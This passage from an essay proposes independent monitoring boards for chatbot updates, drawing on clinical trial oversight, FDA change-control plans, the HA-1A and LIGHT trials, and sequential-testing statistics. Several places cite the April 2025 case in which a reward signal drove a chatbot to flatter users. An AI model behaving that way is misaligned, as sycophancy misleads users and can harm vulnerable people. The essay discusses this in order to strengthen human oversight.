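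Meyer describes a similar approach as a third option, besides testing a product midway or never testing it. Society could require tests on small groups from the outset for innovations likely enough to cause serious harm, as it does for drugs. She adds that nobody can afford a randomized trial of every change. But A/B tests of digital products tend to be quick and cheap, so she thinks the makers of these products have more of a duty to run them.

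Meyer also suggested designing several kinds of corporate review board and testing them against each other and against having no board. Medicine never ran this experiment on its own boards, and she did not expect companies to run it.

### What can change a chatbot's behavior

If changes trigger a review, someone has to define what counts as a change. New weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are the obvious case. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) lists other ways a hospital's AI system can come to behave differently. The hospital can switch to another vendor's model, rewrite the system prompt, redesign the interface, add or remove guardrails that limit what the model may write, or give the model new tools. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026)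 adds edits to the documents in which a chatbot looks up its answers. Such edits can change the answers even if the product's code stays the same. So can a new version of the underlying model, when a company builds its product on a model from another supplier.

A board should treat the addition of memory as its own category of change, because a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can give two people different answers to the same question even if its weights stay the same. Tests that start every conversation from scratch would miss any effect of memory on sycophancy, so the board would also want some tests that use months of accumulated history.

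A board should probably count retiring a model as a change, even if the successor passed its own review long before. Retirement moves the old model's users to a different one all at once, without their having asked for it. It can also remove the version that the developer would return to if something went wrong.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. A sentence added to the system prompt is a small edit, but it is included in every conversation. In April 2025, an edit of that kind quickly undid much of the damage from an update that had involved retraining the model. The developer's expectations are not a much better guide, since it did not foresee that damage.

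In *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) advise ethics boards to assess whether a project needs a new review after any material change to a model's behavior, training data or intended function. This test is more useful because it starts from what the model does, which is what users notice. However, nobody can tell whether behavior has changed materially without measuring it. A workable trigger would probably need two parts. The developer would run the same behavior tests on every version and report any large shift. Some training changes, such as a new reward signal, would trigger review whatever the tests showed, because the tests may not measure what goes wrong, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025.

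### The timing problem

For short trials, where convening a board may be "impractical and of little value," the FDA draft allows sponsors to use one or more independent monitors instead of planned pauses, such as a pause before a higher dose. These monitors can act faster than a committee.

Both could work for a chatbot, with the number of users in place of the dose. A developer could release an update to 1% of users and wait for an independent review of the results before expanding it. For a product with 500 million weekly users, 1% is five million people, about 300 times as many as the hormone trial enrolled. If a harm shows up within days, a sample of that size should be large enough to detect it.

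A pause can catch only quick effects, so the board would have to keep watching for slower harms after the launch. If it takes three months for people to become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, watching five million of them for two days won't reveal it. Meyer makes the same point about any small, brief test before a launch.

A trial planned in Kochi, India, shows how a conventional board would pace its reviews of a chatbot. *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications* (Salini, Ajee and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to randomize 800 patients recovering from heart bypass surgery. Half will get standard care. The other half will also get a wearable heart monitor and a chatbot that asks about their symptoms every day for about 24 days after they leave the hospital, and nurses will respond to the alerts. The trial will test whether this reduces unplanned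 returns to the hospital within 30 days of surgery.

The board will see unblinded safety reports after 200, 400 and 600 patients have enrolled (25%, 50% and 75% of enrollment). It will also do an early review once the first 15 patients have completed 30 days. If the board finds serious, unexpected harm in this early review that the intervention probably or definitely caused, such as a life-threatening decline in at least two patients after bad AI-guided triage, it will recommend suspending the chatbot arm. Only about half of the 15 will have had the chatbot, so this rule can detect only a very large risk.

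The researchers also define beforehand what counts as an error by the AI, such as failing to raise a high-risk alert in the 48 hours before a serious complication, or raising repeated alerts about a patient who is fine. The board will review these errors at its scheduled meetings and try to work out whether the model, the data or the users caused them. A board for a consumer chatbot would need similar definitions, but flattery would be harder to define than a missed complication.

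The researchers will freeze the model for the whole trial, and the ethics committee must approve any modification, so the trial won't test how a board handles updates. They planned to recruit from August 2026 to September 2027 and to publish in early 2028. A consumer developer would be unlikely to leave its product unchanged for that long. The trial's review points also don't transfer directly to a consumer product, because 25% of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 would have been 125 million people. A board would have to do its first review much earlier in the rollout.

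### Agreeing on changes in advance

A board could save time by deciding in advance which changes can go ahead. The FDA already does this for AI medical devices. Ordinarily, a manufacturer that changes an approved device has to file a supplement to its application, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. This process is poorly suited to software that its maker wants to retrain regularly, so Congress passed a law in 2022 that allows changes to be approved in advance through predetermined change control plans.

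In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer of a medical device describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop, test and release them, and what effects they may have. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains that the agency reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application each time, as long as the device remains safe and effective. Deciding whether a change falls inside the plan can be difficult, so the agency provides a flowchart and worked scenarios to help (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

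In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a hypothetical hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Three months after launch, its estimates become unreliable for patients aged 70 and over. Under rules agreed earlier, the hospital switches off the alerts for that group, and those patients go back to standard care. The team finds that a change in hospital routine has altered when data reach the model. Engineers recalibrate it, check that the repair is within the permitted limits, and run the new version for seven days without showing its predictions to clinicians before switching the alerts back on.

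They also propose rules for when a warning sign requires more than a repair. If the model drifts within agreed limits and patients seem unaffected, the team keeps monitoring it. If the decline might be hurting patients, the team tests the corrected model in a formal trial. After a major failure, the hospital pauses the system until a full trial shows that it works.

A chatbot developer could agree on a similar plan with a board. It could also test silently, by having the new model answer copies of real questions without showing users the answers. This would reveal some flattery, but not how people respond to being flattered for weeks. Fosset and colleagues say that their scheme, which they wrote for models that predict risks, is not sufficient for language models.

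The hardest part of writing a plan for a chatbot would be setting the limits. A plan that allowed "adjustments to reward signals" would have covered the April 2025 update, so the limits would need to describe behavior, such as how often the model endorses a user's plainly bad plan. A medical device also has a defined purpose. Eto and colleagues want researchers to state what an AI system does, for whom, in what setting, and which decisions nobody may base on it, and they do not accept "everyone" as the answer to "for whom." A consumer chatbot is for nearly everyone, so the developer and the board would have to choose particular uses to protect, such as conversations with teenagers or with people in a crisis.

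Rosenthal and colleagues would go further and drop fixed versions. Under what they call dynamic deployment, a hospital's AI system keeps learning while people use it, and researchers measure the results continuously. They treat the model, its users, the interface and the updating process as one system and judge it by outcomes such as patients' health. Their precedent is a type of early drug trial in which a statistical model learns from each patient's result and adjusts how the trial assigns the next patients. A hospital could run such a system as one arm of a trial or without a control group. Rosenthal and colleagues think dynamic deployment might be too risky for surgical robots or for systems that work with no human involved.

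Judging the whole system suits a chatbot, because memory, system prompts and users' habits all shape what it does. But Rosenthal and colleagues do not think it necessary to find out which part of the system caused a change in outcomes, which a board would need to know if it wanted a developer to undo something. They also count learning from users' preferences among the useful forms of feedback, though this is roughly how OpenAI's thumbs-up signal weakened the check on sycophancy. If a chatbot learned continuously in this way, its board would have to review the feedback it was learning from as well as the resulting behavior.

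### What monitoring caught in two health apps

Two small trials have already combined a continually changing algorithm with preset rules for handling problems (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026, *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*). Oralytics encouraged 79 dental patients in Los Angeles to brush their teeth properly, and MiWaves tried to help 122 people aged 18 to 25 cut down on cannabis. In each trial, an algorithm decided twice a day whether to send a participant a prompt. The algorithm revised its decision rules weekly in Oralytics and daily in MiWaves.

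The researchers sorted possible problems into three tiers. Red problems harm participants' experience or make the data useless, and need urgent repair. Yellow problems stop the algorithm from learning or choosing properly. Green problems need only documentation, so that analysts can allow for them later. The researchers also set up automatic fallbacks. Each morning, for example, Oralytics prepared a backup schedule of prompts for the rest of each participant's trial. If the MiWaves algorithm failed to choose, the system sent a prompt with 50% probability.

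These arrangements proved useful. The Oralytics algorithm crashed twice, and participants' phones used the backup schedule until engineers restarted it the next day. On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants but nobody updated the algorithm, and one participant got the choice meant for another, which engineers fixed within a day. The MiWaves computer later ran out of memory twice, so the team added a red check for low memory, which fired once.

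The original red checks never fired in either trial. They were designed to flag participants getting far too many or too few prompts, and probabilities outside the set limits. Oralytics staff did notice that very few people had prompts scheduled, but they traced this to faulty communication between parts of the software, and the algorithm was working correctly.

The monitoring, then, caught broken software. Nothing at OpenAI was broken in that sense in April 2025. The training worked, the servers ran, and the model did what its reward signals encouraged. Trella and colleagues deliberately limit the yellow tier to technical failures and exclude flaws in what the algorithm learns. The MiWaves algorithm was rewarded when participants engaged with the app, not when they used less cannabis. If engagement and cannabis use had risen together, that would not have triggered any of the red checks they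 describe, and neither trial had a control arm that could have shown it.

Trella and colleagues present automatic monitoring as an addition to a board, and using both seems right. Automatic checks can react within minutes to faults that someone has foreseen. A board is slower, but its members can ask whether the algorithm is pursuing the right goal.

### A sample triage scheme

The scheme below combines these ideas as an illustration. None of the works discussed here proposes it, and the percentages and deadlines are guesses that a real board would have to revise. The tier colors come from Trella and colleagues, but the tiers here classify changes instead of faults.

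| Tier | Which changes | Who reviews them, and when | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Repairs and design changes that leave the standard behavior tests unchanged | The developer logs them; the board checks a random sample every month | The launch goes ahead |
| Yellow | Edits to system prompts, tools, guardrails or reference documents, within limits the board has approved | An independent monitor compares old and new versions within two working days | The rollout waits at 1% of users |
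| Red | New weights or reward signals; new memory features; replacing or retiring a model; any launch without an A/B test; any change that fails a behavior test or worries expert testers | The board meets within a week, and again before the rollout passes 10% | The rollout waits at 1%, then at 10%, and the old version stays available |

The April 2025 update would have been rated red from the start because it included a new reward signal, and the testers' misgivings alone would also have been enough for that rating. During the first week, about five million people would have had the new model, instead of everyone. It is less certain that the board would then have stopped the update, because the A/B results looked good and the extra week would have helped only if someone had used it to measure flattery.

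The scheme needs an exception for emergencies. OpenAI was right to hurry when it edited the system prompt that April, but under the yellow rule it would have had to stop at 1% and wait for the monitor. A developer should be free to immediately restore an earlier version or limit an ongoing harm, then explain its action to the board the next day. Because the exception would be tempting to overuse, the board should count how often the developer uses it.

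Developers could also avoid the red tier by splitting a large change into small ones. Even if no one intends it, a year of harmless-looking edits may add up to a very different chatbot. The board could guard against this by comparing the current version with the one from six months earlier, as well as with the one just before it. The developer would have to keep old versions in working order to make this possible.

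The developer would have to sort the changes first, because nobody else knows what has changed. This is the scheme's weakest point, and the monthly sample only partly addresses it. The workload is easier to defend. If major updates came at the pace of GPT-4o's first year, the board would receive about five red cases a year, which is demanding but possible for members with other jobs. Yellow cases would come far more often, so they go to a professional monitor.

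Some changes in behavior happen without a launch that would trigger a review. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that a chatbot's behavior depends partly on who is using it, so it can change while the developer does nothing. For example, a chatbot's risks would change if many more teenagers started asking it for advice about their troubles. A board would therefore also need to meet on fixed dates, perhaps every three months, even when the developer had nothing new to submit.

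## Giving the board comparative data

A board that meets at the right moment still needs to find out whether the new version is doing harm. A trial board can compare the arms, but outsiders don't see any results from a chatbot's A/B test.

### Why a trial board sees everything

Harms that are common even without the drug show up only when someone compares the trial's arms, but people outside the monitoring board can do this. The FDA describes safety teams that see the side effects in each arm but not whether the drug works. Such a team decides whether a side effect looks serious and unexpected enough to report to the agency. The board has to decide whether the trial should continue, so it also needs data on the drug's benefits.

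The board also needs to know which arm is getting the new drug. If that arm has had more strokes than the placebo arm, the board might stop the trial on fairly modest evidence. If the placebo arm has had more strokes by the same margin, the difference favors the drug, and the board would want stronger evidence before ending the trial early. Thomas Fleming, a biostatistician at the University of Washington, told the FDA's 2001 public meeting that he had asked colleagues what frustrated them most about serving on boards, and a surprising number named proposals to blind the board itself.

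### The statistician in the middle

In clinical trials, an independent statistician usually prepares the closed report and presents it to the board. This person has no vote and is separate from the statistician who sits on the board. The FDA prefers someone from outside the company who takes no part in discussions about changing the trial. But outsiders often know the trial less well, and the statistician must understand it well enough to produce useful analyses.

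Jay Siegel, a senior FDA official, gave two examples at the 2001 meeting of what happens when the roles mix. One was a government-sponsored trial of a clot-dissolving drug for stroke. With about three quarters of the data in, the trial's leaders proposed enlarging it and changing the main outcome from patients' neurological condition after 24 hours to their disability after 90 days. They had a sensible reason, but a statistician who had seen the interim results had joined their discussions and helped present the proposal to the FDA. The agency told them to finish the trial as planned and start another with the new outcome. Both trials found that the drug worked, though the first trial's interim results had in fact looked better for the new outcome.

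In the other example, a company wanted to extend a trial. Its own statistician had prepared the interim results and then attended the planning meetings. The company produced affidavits stating that nobody had shared the results. Siegel remarked that the affidavits didn't mention whether the statistician had smiled or nodded when colleagues proposed the extension.

Readers can sometimes guess the comparative results even from the open report. Fleming describes a cancer trial in which doctors expect 15% of patients to survive for two years. If the combined figure for both arms is 25%, readers can guess that the new treatment is working. A chatbot developer could make a similar guess from combined complaint figures, because it knows how many complaints it got before the test began.

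Sometimes a sponsor needs to know something about the interim results, for example to decide whether to build a factory. Siegel advised asking the board written questions with yes-or-no answers. The sponsor can then find out whether the chance of success is above 60% without learning the exact number.

### HA-1A: changing the plan after seeing the results

Around 1990 the biotechnology company Centocor tested HA-1A, an antibody against a bacterial toxin, in patients with sepsis. The monitoring board reviewed the data when two thirds of them were ready. Centocor's vice president for research and development attended the closed session and saw the results. A statistics firm working for Centocor had written the board's report, and the firm's president chaired the board.

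Centocor then sent the FDA a revised plan for analyzing the trial and said it had not seen any data. The new plan counted deaths after 14 days instead of 28, changed which groups of infected patients mattered most, and used a different statistical method. Some revisions were useful, because the original plan was vague. But the vice president and the statistics firm had approved the revisions after seeing the results under both plans. Both assured the FDA that seeing the results had not influenced them.

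The drug's apparent benefit depended heavily on which patients were counted. Among patients with confirmed gram-negative bacteremia, the kind of bloodstream infection HA-1A was meant to treat, 30% of those on the drug had died by day 28, compared with 49% on placebo. Among all 543 treated patients, the figures were 39% and 43%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

According to Siegel, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial with a p-value of 0.012 for mortality. When the FDA followed the original plan, as far as it could understand it, the p-value was 0.6. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if the drug has no effect, so a useless drug would produce a result like the first in about one trial in 80 and a result like the second in more than half.

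The FDA did not approve HA-1A. In a history of the drug, Luce (1993) attributes this partly to the departure from the original design, but Siegel said the main reason was that the trial had not succeeded.

The agency asked for a second trial. Siegel recalled that some people at the company thought it unethical to give anyone a placebo because they were convinced that the drug had to work. *Treatment of septic shock with human monoclonal antibody HA-1A* (1994) reports that, among patients with confirmed gram-negative bacteremia, 33% of those on HA-1A and 32% of those on placebo died within 14 days. Among the other patients, who could not have benefited, 41% died on HA-1A and 37% on placebo. The p-value for harm was 0.073. The trial's rule was to stop if it fell below 0.1, the trade publication BioWorld noted, so the trial ended.

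Centocor was also testing HA-1A in children with a related infection. It paused that trial and asked the FDA to review the interim data and say whether the trial could resume. The FDA suggested that the trial's own board review the results of both trials instead, and the board recommended continuing. About two years later, Centocor proposed significant changes to the children's trial. Because the FDA had never seen that trial's interim results, it could judge the proposal without knowing whom the changes would favor.

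### LIGHT: publicizing an early result

The second failure involved Contrave, a diet pill that combines naltrexone and bupropion. The FDA worried that it might cause heart attacks and strokes, so it required a large trial called LIGHT. Nissen, Wolski and colleagues describe what happened in *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2016).

The trial randomly assigned 8,910 overweight or obese people to the drug or a placebo and counted heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. After about a quarter of the expected events, the FDA would consider approving the drug if the results ruled out a doubling of the risk. The trial would then continue until it could rule out a 40% increase. The company, Orexigen, needed the early results to apply for approval, so everyone agreed on a data access plan. A small team at the company would see the results and then take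 no further part in the trial.

In November 2013 the board released early results to Orexigen suggesting that the drug had cut cardiovascular risk by 41%. According to PharmaLive's *Orexigen CEO Pledged To Keep Data Secret, But Not From Himself*, the company disclosed the results to more than 100 people, and its chief executive had made clear that he intended to see them. The FDA approved the drug in September 2014 but said that too many people knew the results for the trial to serve as the final proof of safety. In March 2015 a patent claiming that the drug reduced cardiovascular risk made the early results public, and news reports treated them as evidence of a benefit.

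By then the trial had reached its halfway analysis:

| Share of expected events | Events on drug | Events on placebo | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35 | 59 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 90 | 102 | 0.88 |
| 64% (when the trial ended) | 119 | 124 | 0.95 |

Between the first analysis and the second, the drug arm had 55 new events and the placebo arm 43, the reverse of the early pattern. Nissen and colleagues found that much of the drug's early advantage came from people who had already stopped taking their pills. Among them, 12 in the placebo arm had died of cardiovascular causes, compared with one in the drug arm, and the drug is unlikely to explain that difference.

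The academics leading the trial decided that the leak had ruined it. In May 2015 they recommended ending it and released some of the halfway results to correct the impression of a benefit. The companies agreed to stop, so the trial never established whether the drug raised the risk by less than 40%. Nissen and colleagues expected a new trial to take at least three to four years. Investors sued, and according to a summary by the law firm Goodwin, Orexigen had refused to authorize a press release with the weaker figures and had told investors that the trial was continuing.

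A chatbot developer could do something similar without breaking any agreement. If users of a new version reported feeling less lonely after a week, the company might announce that result, and few people would hear if the difference later disappeared.

### Who could be blinded in an A/B test?

A software company's staff normally see the results of an A/B test by arm, as Centocor's vice president did in the HA-1A trial. To copy medicine, a developer would have to show a board the results by arm and stop its own staff from seeing them, and the second would be much harder than the first.

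"Blinding" can mean two things here: users don't know which version they have, or interested staff don't see the interim results.

Developers can blind users in tests of many updates, because the interface looks the same and the developer can tell everyone that a test is under way without saying which version they have. This would be more open than a silent test, and users' expectations would affect both arms about equally. Some people will still notice a change in tone and compare answers with friends. Blinding won't work for a new voice or a visible memory feature, so the board should be warier of how people say they feel in those tests.

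Blinding the staff is harder. Engineers need to see at once if one version is crashing, and the company's own computers hold all the data. Tests may last only days, so a company that had to wait for an outside statistician would lose much of the speed that makes these tests useful. The company could still restrict who sees what. Engineers would see crashes and response times for each version, and a safety team would see harms. The executives who decide on the launch would see neither the harms nor the user ratings until the board had reviewed them. But staff would still talk to each other about the results, and outsiders could not easily check whether the restrictions were being followed.

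A simpler safeguard would prevent much of what went wrong with HA-1A. Before the test starts, the developer would send the board a dated list of what it will measure, which users it will count and what result would justify a launch. The developer could still change the plan later, but the board would see both versions. This would not stop a company from publicizing early results, as Orexigen did, so the charter would also need a rule about announcements.

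People who judge individual conversations should also be blind. The FDA advises trial boards to let a separate committee, which doesn't know who got which treatment, decide whether a particular patient had a heart attack, because board members know the results for each treatment group. Clinicians who rate conversations for flattery or poor handling of a crisis should not know which version of the AI wrote them. They may sometimes recognize a version by its style, but this precaution takes little effort.

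### What the board would receive

No company or regulator seems to have published a list of the data such a board should get. The following example is based on what trial boards receive and on what was missing at OpenAI in April 2025.

| Item | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Harms and benefits by arm | Signs of crisis or dependence, flattery, correct answers, user ratings | To judge whether the update is worth its risks |
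| Subgroup results | The same figures for teenagers, heavy users and people who had shown distress before the test | To find harm that the average hides |
| Long-term holdout | A random group that keeps the old version for months after the launch | To find slow harms |
| Transcript samples | Conversations from both arms, some random and some flagged | To find problems that nobody thought to count |
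| Expert testers' concerns | Their own notes, with the number who had doubts | To keep a vague warning from disappearing in a summary |
| Complaints and people who left | Reports from users and relatives, and departures by arm | To learn about people who no longer appear in the usage data |

The holdout would be the hardest item to get, because the developer would have to keep perhaps 1% of users on the old version after the launch. Running two models costs money, and some people would miss out on improvements. Urgent safety fixes should therefore go to both groups, and the board should be able to end the holdout if the old version proves worse. If the company launches three more updates during the holdout, the comparison will show only the combined effect of all the updates, and the board would need the individual A/B tests to work out which one was responsible.

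The statistician should define subgroups such as heavy users by how much people used the chatbot in the month before the test, not during it. If the new version is so appealing that lonely people start spending hours with it, the heavy users in that arm will include more lonely people than the heavy users in the other arm. Comparing the two groups would then mix up the chatbot's effects with differences in who was using it.

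For the same reason, everyone should be counted in the arm they were randomly assigned to, even if they stop using the product. LIGHT did this, although only 37.5% of the drug arm and 26.3% of the placebo arm were still taking their pills after one year. The researchers kept counting heart attacks in most of those who had stopped. They also analyzed separately the people still taking the pills, because including everyone who had stopped could hide a real harm. A board for a chatbot would want both analyses.

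The developer would supply all these figures, so the independent statistician would need access to the raw counts and the original list of who got which version. One simple check is to compare the number of people in each arm. If the developer assigned equal numbers but the report covers noticeably fewer people with the new version, the board should ask why.

### What developers can already measure

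OpenAI can estimate some of these harms. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it estimated how many people show signs of a crisis in a given week. The figures below apply its percentages to 800 million weekly users, the number its chief executive had recently given, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
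|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers should not be added. They also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because psychosis and suicidal thoughts are common enough that many of these people would have had them without a chatbot. If OpenAI published the same percentages for both arms of an A/B test, outsiders could begin to see whether an update made things worse.

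They would still have to allow for detection errors. OpenAI warns that to catch a useful share of rare cases, it has to accept some false alarms, and these can hide a real change. For example, an A/B test might have a million people in each arm, with 100 people using the old version and 200 using the new one in crisis in a given week. If the detection software catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags one in a thousand other people, it will flag about 1,090 people in the old arm and 1,180 in the new one. The measured number would be only 8% higher in the new arm, even though the true number is twice as high.

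A board could reduce this problem by having clinicians review a random sample of flagged conversations from each arm, though disagreement among clinicians would limit the benefit. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular responses were desirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also expects to keep changing its definitions and methods, so later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. This is another reason for a board to compare two arms in the same week with the same software, instead of comparing this year with last year.

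OpenAI also compares versions on deliberately difficult test conversations. In more than 1,000 such conversations about mental health, the new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 92% of the time, according to OpenAI's automated grader, compared with 27% for the previous version. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable responses from the new version than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard pre-release tests. These comparisons are useful, but they cover only the model's responses, and a board would also want data on how those responses affect users.

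### What randomized studies have found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

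In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, people using either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people using text, though the advantage faded with heavy use. The researchers had adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, but the assigned condition affected that time. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Adjusting for something the treatment changes can distort a comparison. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no overall effect of the assigned condition on the outcomes.

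In both versions of the paper, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The researchers controlled for initial loneliness but did not assign the amount of use, so it remains unclear whether heavy use made people lonelier or people who were becoming lonelier used the chatbot more. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season might explain both changes. A board comparing two versions of a chatbot would avoid this last problem because the old version serves as the control.

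More recent work has not settled the matter. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. By contrast, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds mixed evidence on companions and no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem, but notes that systematic studies are lacking.

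None of these trials was large enough to show whether chatbots cause rare crises. At OpenAI's estimated rate, fewer than one person in a group of 981 would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Developers have enough users to study such harms, and they already assign people to versions at random. If they added a few questions about loneliness and relationships to an ordinary A/B test, they could learn more than researchers can from most university studies.

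### Privacy

Some of the data a board would want is very private. Users tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts, often with details that identify them or someone else. Removing names does not make a conversation anonymous if it mentions a small town, a rare disease and a recent divorce.

Much of the package can be prepared without anyone reading the conversations. Software can classify them and pass on only the totals for each arm, and the statistician can withhold figures for groups so small that someone might recognize a member. The companion research to the MIT trial worked partly this way. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes how that study combined an analysis of conversations with surveys of users.

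But software detects only the problems that someone has specified. A few people would still have to read conversations to notice new ones, and the board should probably leave most of this reading to trained reviewers who work in a secure system and cannot copy anything out. The reviewers could read conversations from users who volunteer them, plus a smaller number of flagged conversations with identifying details removed. Volunteers are unlikely to be typical, and someone who is becoming paranoid is especially unlikely to volunteer. The company may also have no record of conversations that users deleted. The board would have to accept these gaps, and the statistician should report how large they are in each arm.

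### Harms outside the app

A chat log may contain signs of suicidal planning, but it usually won't show whether the person died, went to the hospital or got help from a friend. A developer could send short surveys to a random sample from each arm, including people who had stopped using the chatbot, and ask about sleep, relationships, work and medical care. People in serious trouble may not answer, so the board should check whether response rates differ between arms. For a smaller group, researchers could ask permission to consult medical records, which would give the board outcomes closer to those in a drug trial. Collecting these records would take months, which is too slow for deciding whether to expand a rollout next week but would suit the long-term holdout.

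Complaints would fill some of the remaining gaps. For example, a relative may write to the company about a breakdown that the user never mentioned. Complaints can't establish a rate, because most people never complain and a news story can prompt many complaints at once, but the board can use them to decide what to count in the next comparison. Where possible, the company should record which version the user had, so that the statistician can sort complaints by arm.

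### Researcher access under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act already lets some outside researchers request company data. National regulators can approve researchers who want to study systemic risks, which include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and the company must then provide the data. Researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The European Commission's detailed rules, which took effect in October 2025, list the results of A/B tests on new features as an example of data researchers can request.

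Researchers' access to platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to a board's access than anything else in current law. But it covers only online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has formally designated. Legislators had mainly social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind. If the Commission designated only a chatbot's search feature, researchers might have no right to data about its other conversations. A company can also ask the regulator to amend a request if it doesn't have the data, or if handing them over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

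The procedure is also too slow to replace a board. Researchers apply for data for a particular project and publish their findings later, whereas a board would have to give advice while a rollout was paused at 1%. Researchers with this access would be more useful as a check on the board. They could request the A/B results it had used, repeat the analysis and publish a different conclusion if they reached one.

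## Deciding when the evidence is strong enough to stop

Once a board has the comparison, it must decide how large a difference justifies acting. Medical statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1960s, and most of their methods also apply to A/B tests.

### Why repeated looks mislead

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, or 5%. A test of a useless drug therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but only if the researchers test once. If they look at the growing data five times at equal intervals, the chance that at least one look will seem significant is about 14%. It is 19% with ten looks and 25% with twenty, according to the University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring*, a set of course slides. Someone who never stopped looking would be certain to get a false alarm eventually. (Five looks don't add up to 25% because each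 one includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree.)

In 1974, the statistician Klim McPherson described the problem and a remedy. If researchers plan ten looks and use a threshold of 1.07% at each, the overall chance of a false alarm returns to 5%, as the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* explains. Web companies later had the same problem. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* gives an example in which testing after every observation produces false alarms 26.1% of the time, and notes that at least one testing tool came with code for stopping automatically at the first significant result. A developer who checks a two-week test every morning looks 14 times, so the chance of a false alarm is between 19% and 25%.

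The Coronary Drug Project, which began enrolling patients in 1966, came close to making this mistake. It compared five drugs with a placebo in 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack. One of the drugs was clofibrate, which lowers cholesterol. On three occasions in the first 30 months, deaths in the clofibrate group were low enough to pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance. The monitoring committee kept the trial going anyway. By the end, 25.5% of the men on clofibrate had died, compared with 25.4% of those on placebo.

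In a chapter of DeMets, Furberg and Friedman's *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (2006), Paul Canner explains why the committee held back. Its members knew that because they were checking the data repeatedly and comparing five drugs with placebo each time, the chance of at least one false alarm might be as high as 30% or 35%. If they had believed the early figures, doctors might have spent years giving heart attack survivors a drug that did not help them live longer.

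### Setting the boundary in advance

The standard solution is to demand stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial stays near 5%. Statisticians usually express the evidence as a z-score, which is the difference between the arms divided by its standard error (a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance). With a single look, a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. For five equally spaced looks, the three best-known boundaries are:

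| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 | 4.562 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.413 | 3.226 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.413 | 2.634 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.413 | 2.281 | 3 |
| 5 (final) | 2.413 | 2.040 | 1.96 |

The Pocock boundary is the same at every look, which makes it the easiest of the three to cross early but also makes the final look harder to pass. A trial that finishes with a z-score of 2.2 fails under this boundary, though it would have succeeded if nobody had looked early. Researchers have to enroll more patients to make up for this, and Pocock himself recommends against using his boundary.

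The O'Brien-Fleming boundary starts very high and falls with each look. Its value is 4.562 divided by the square root of the look's number, so at the second look it is 4.562/√2, or 3.226. This suits trials because early results rest on few patients and can swing widely. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, illustrate this with a simulated trial of a treatment that has no effect. Partway through, 45 of 143 patients in one arm and 29 of 143 in the other have had a good outcome, a difference that is significant at the 5% level. At the end of the trial the gap is still 16 patients, but the arms are much larger, so the difference is no longer significant.

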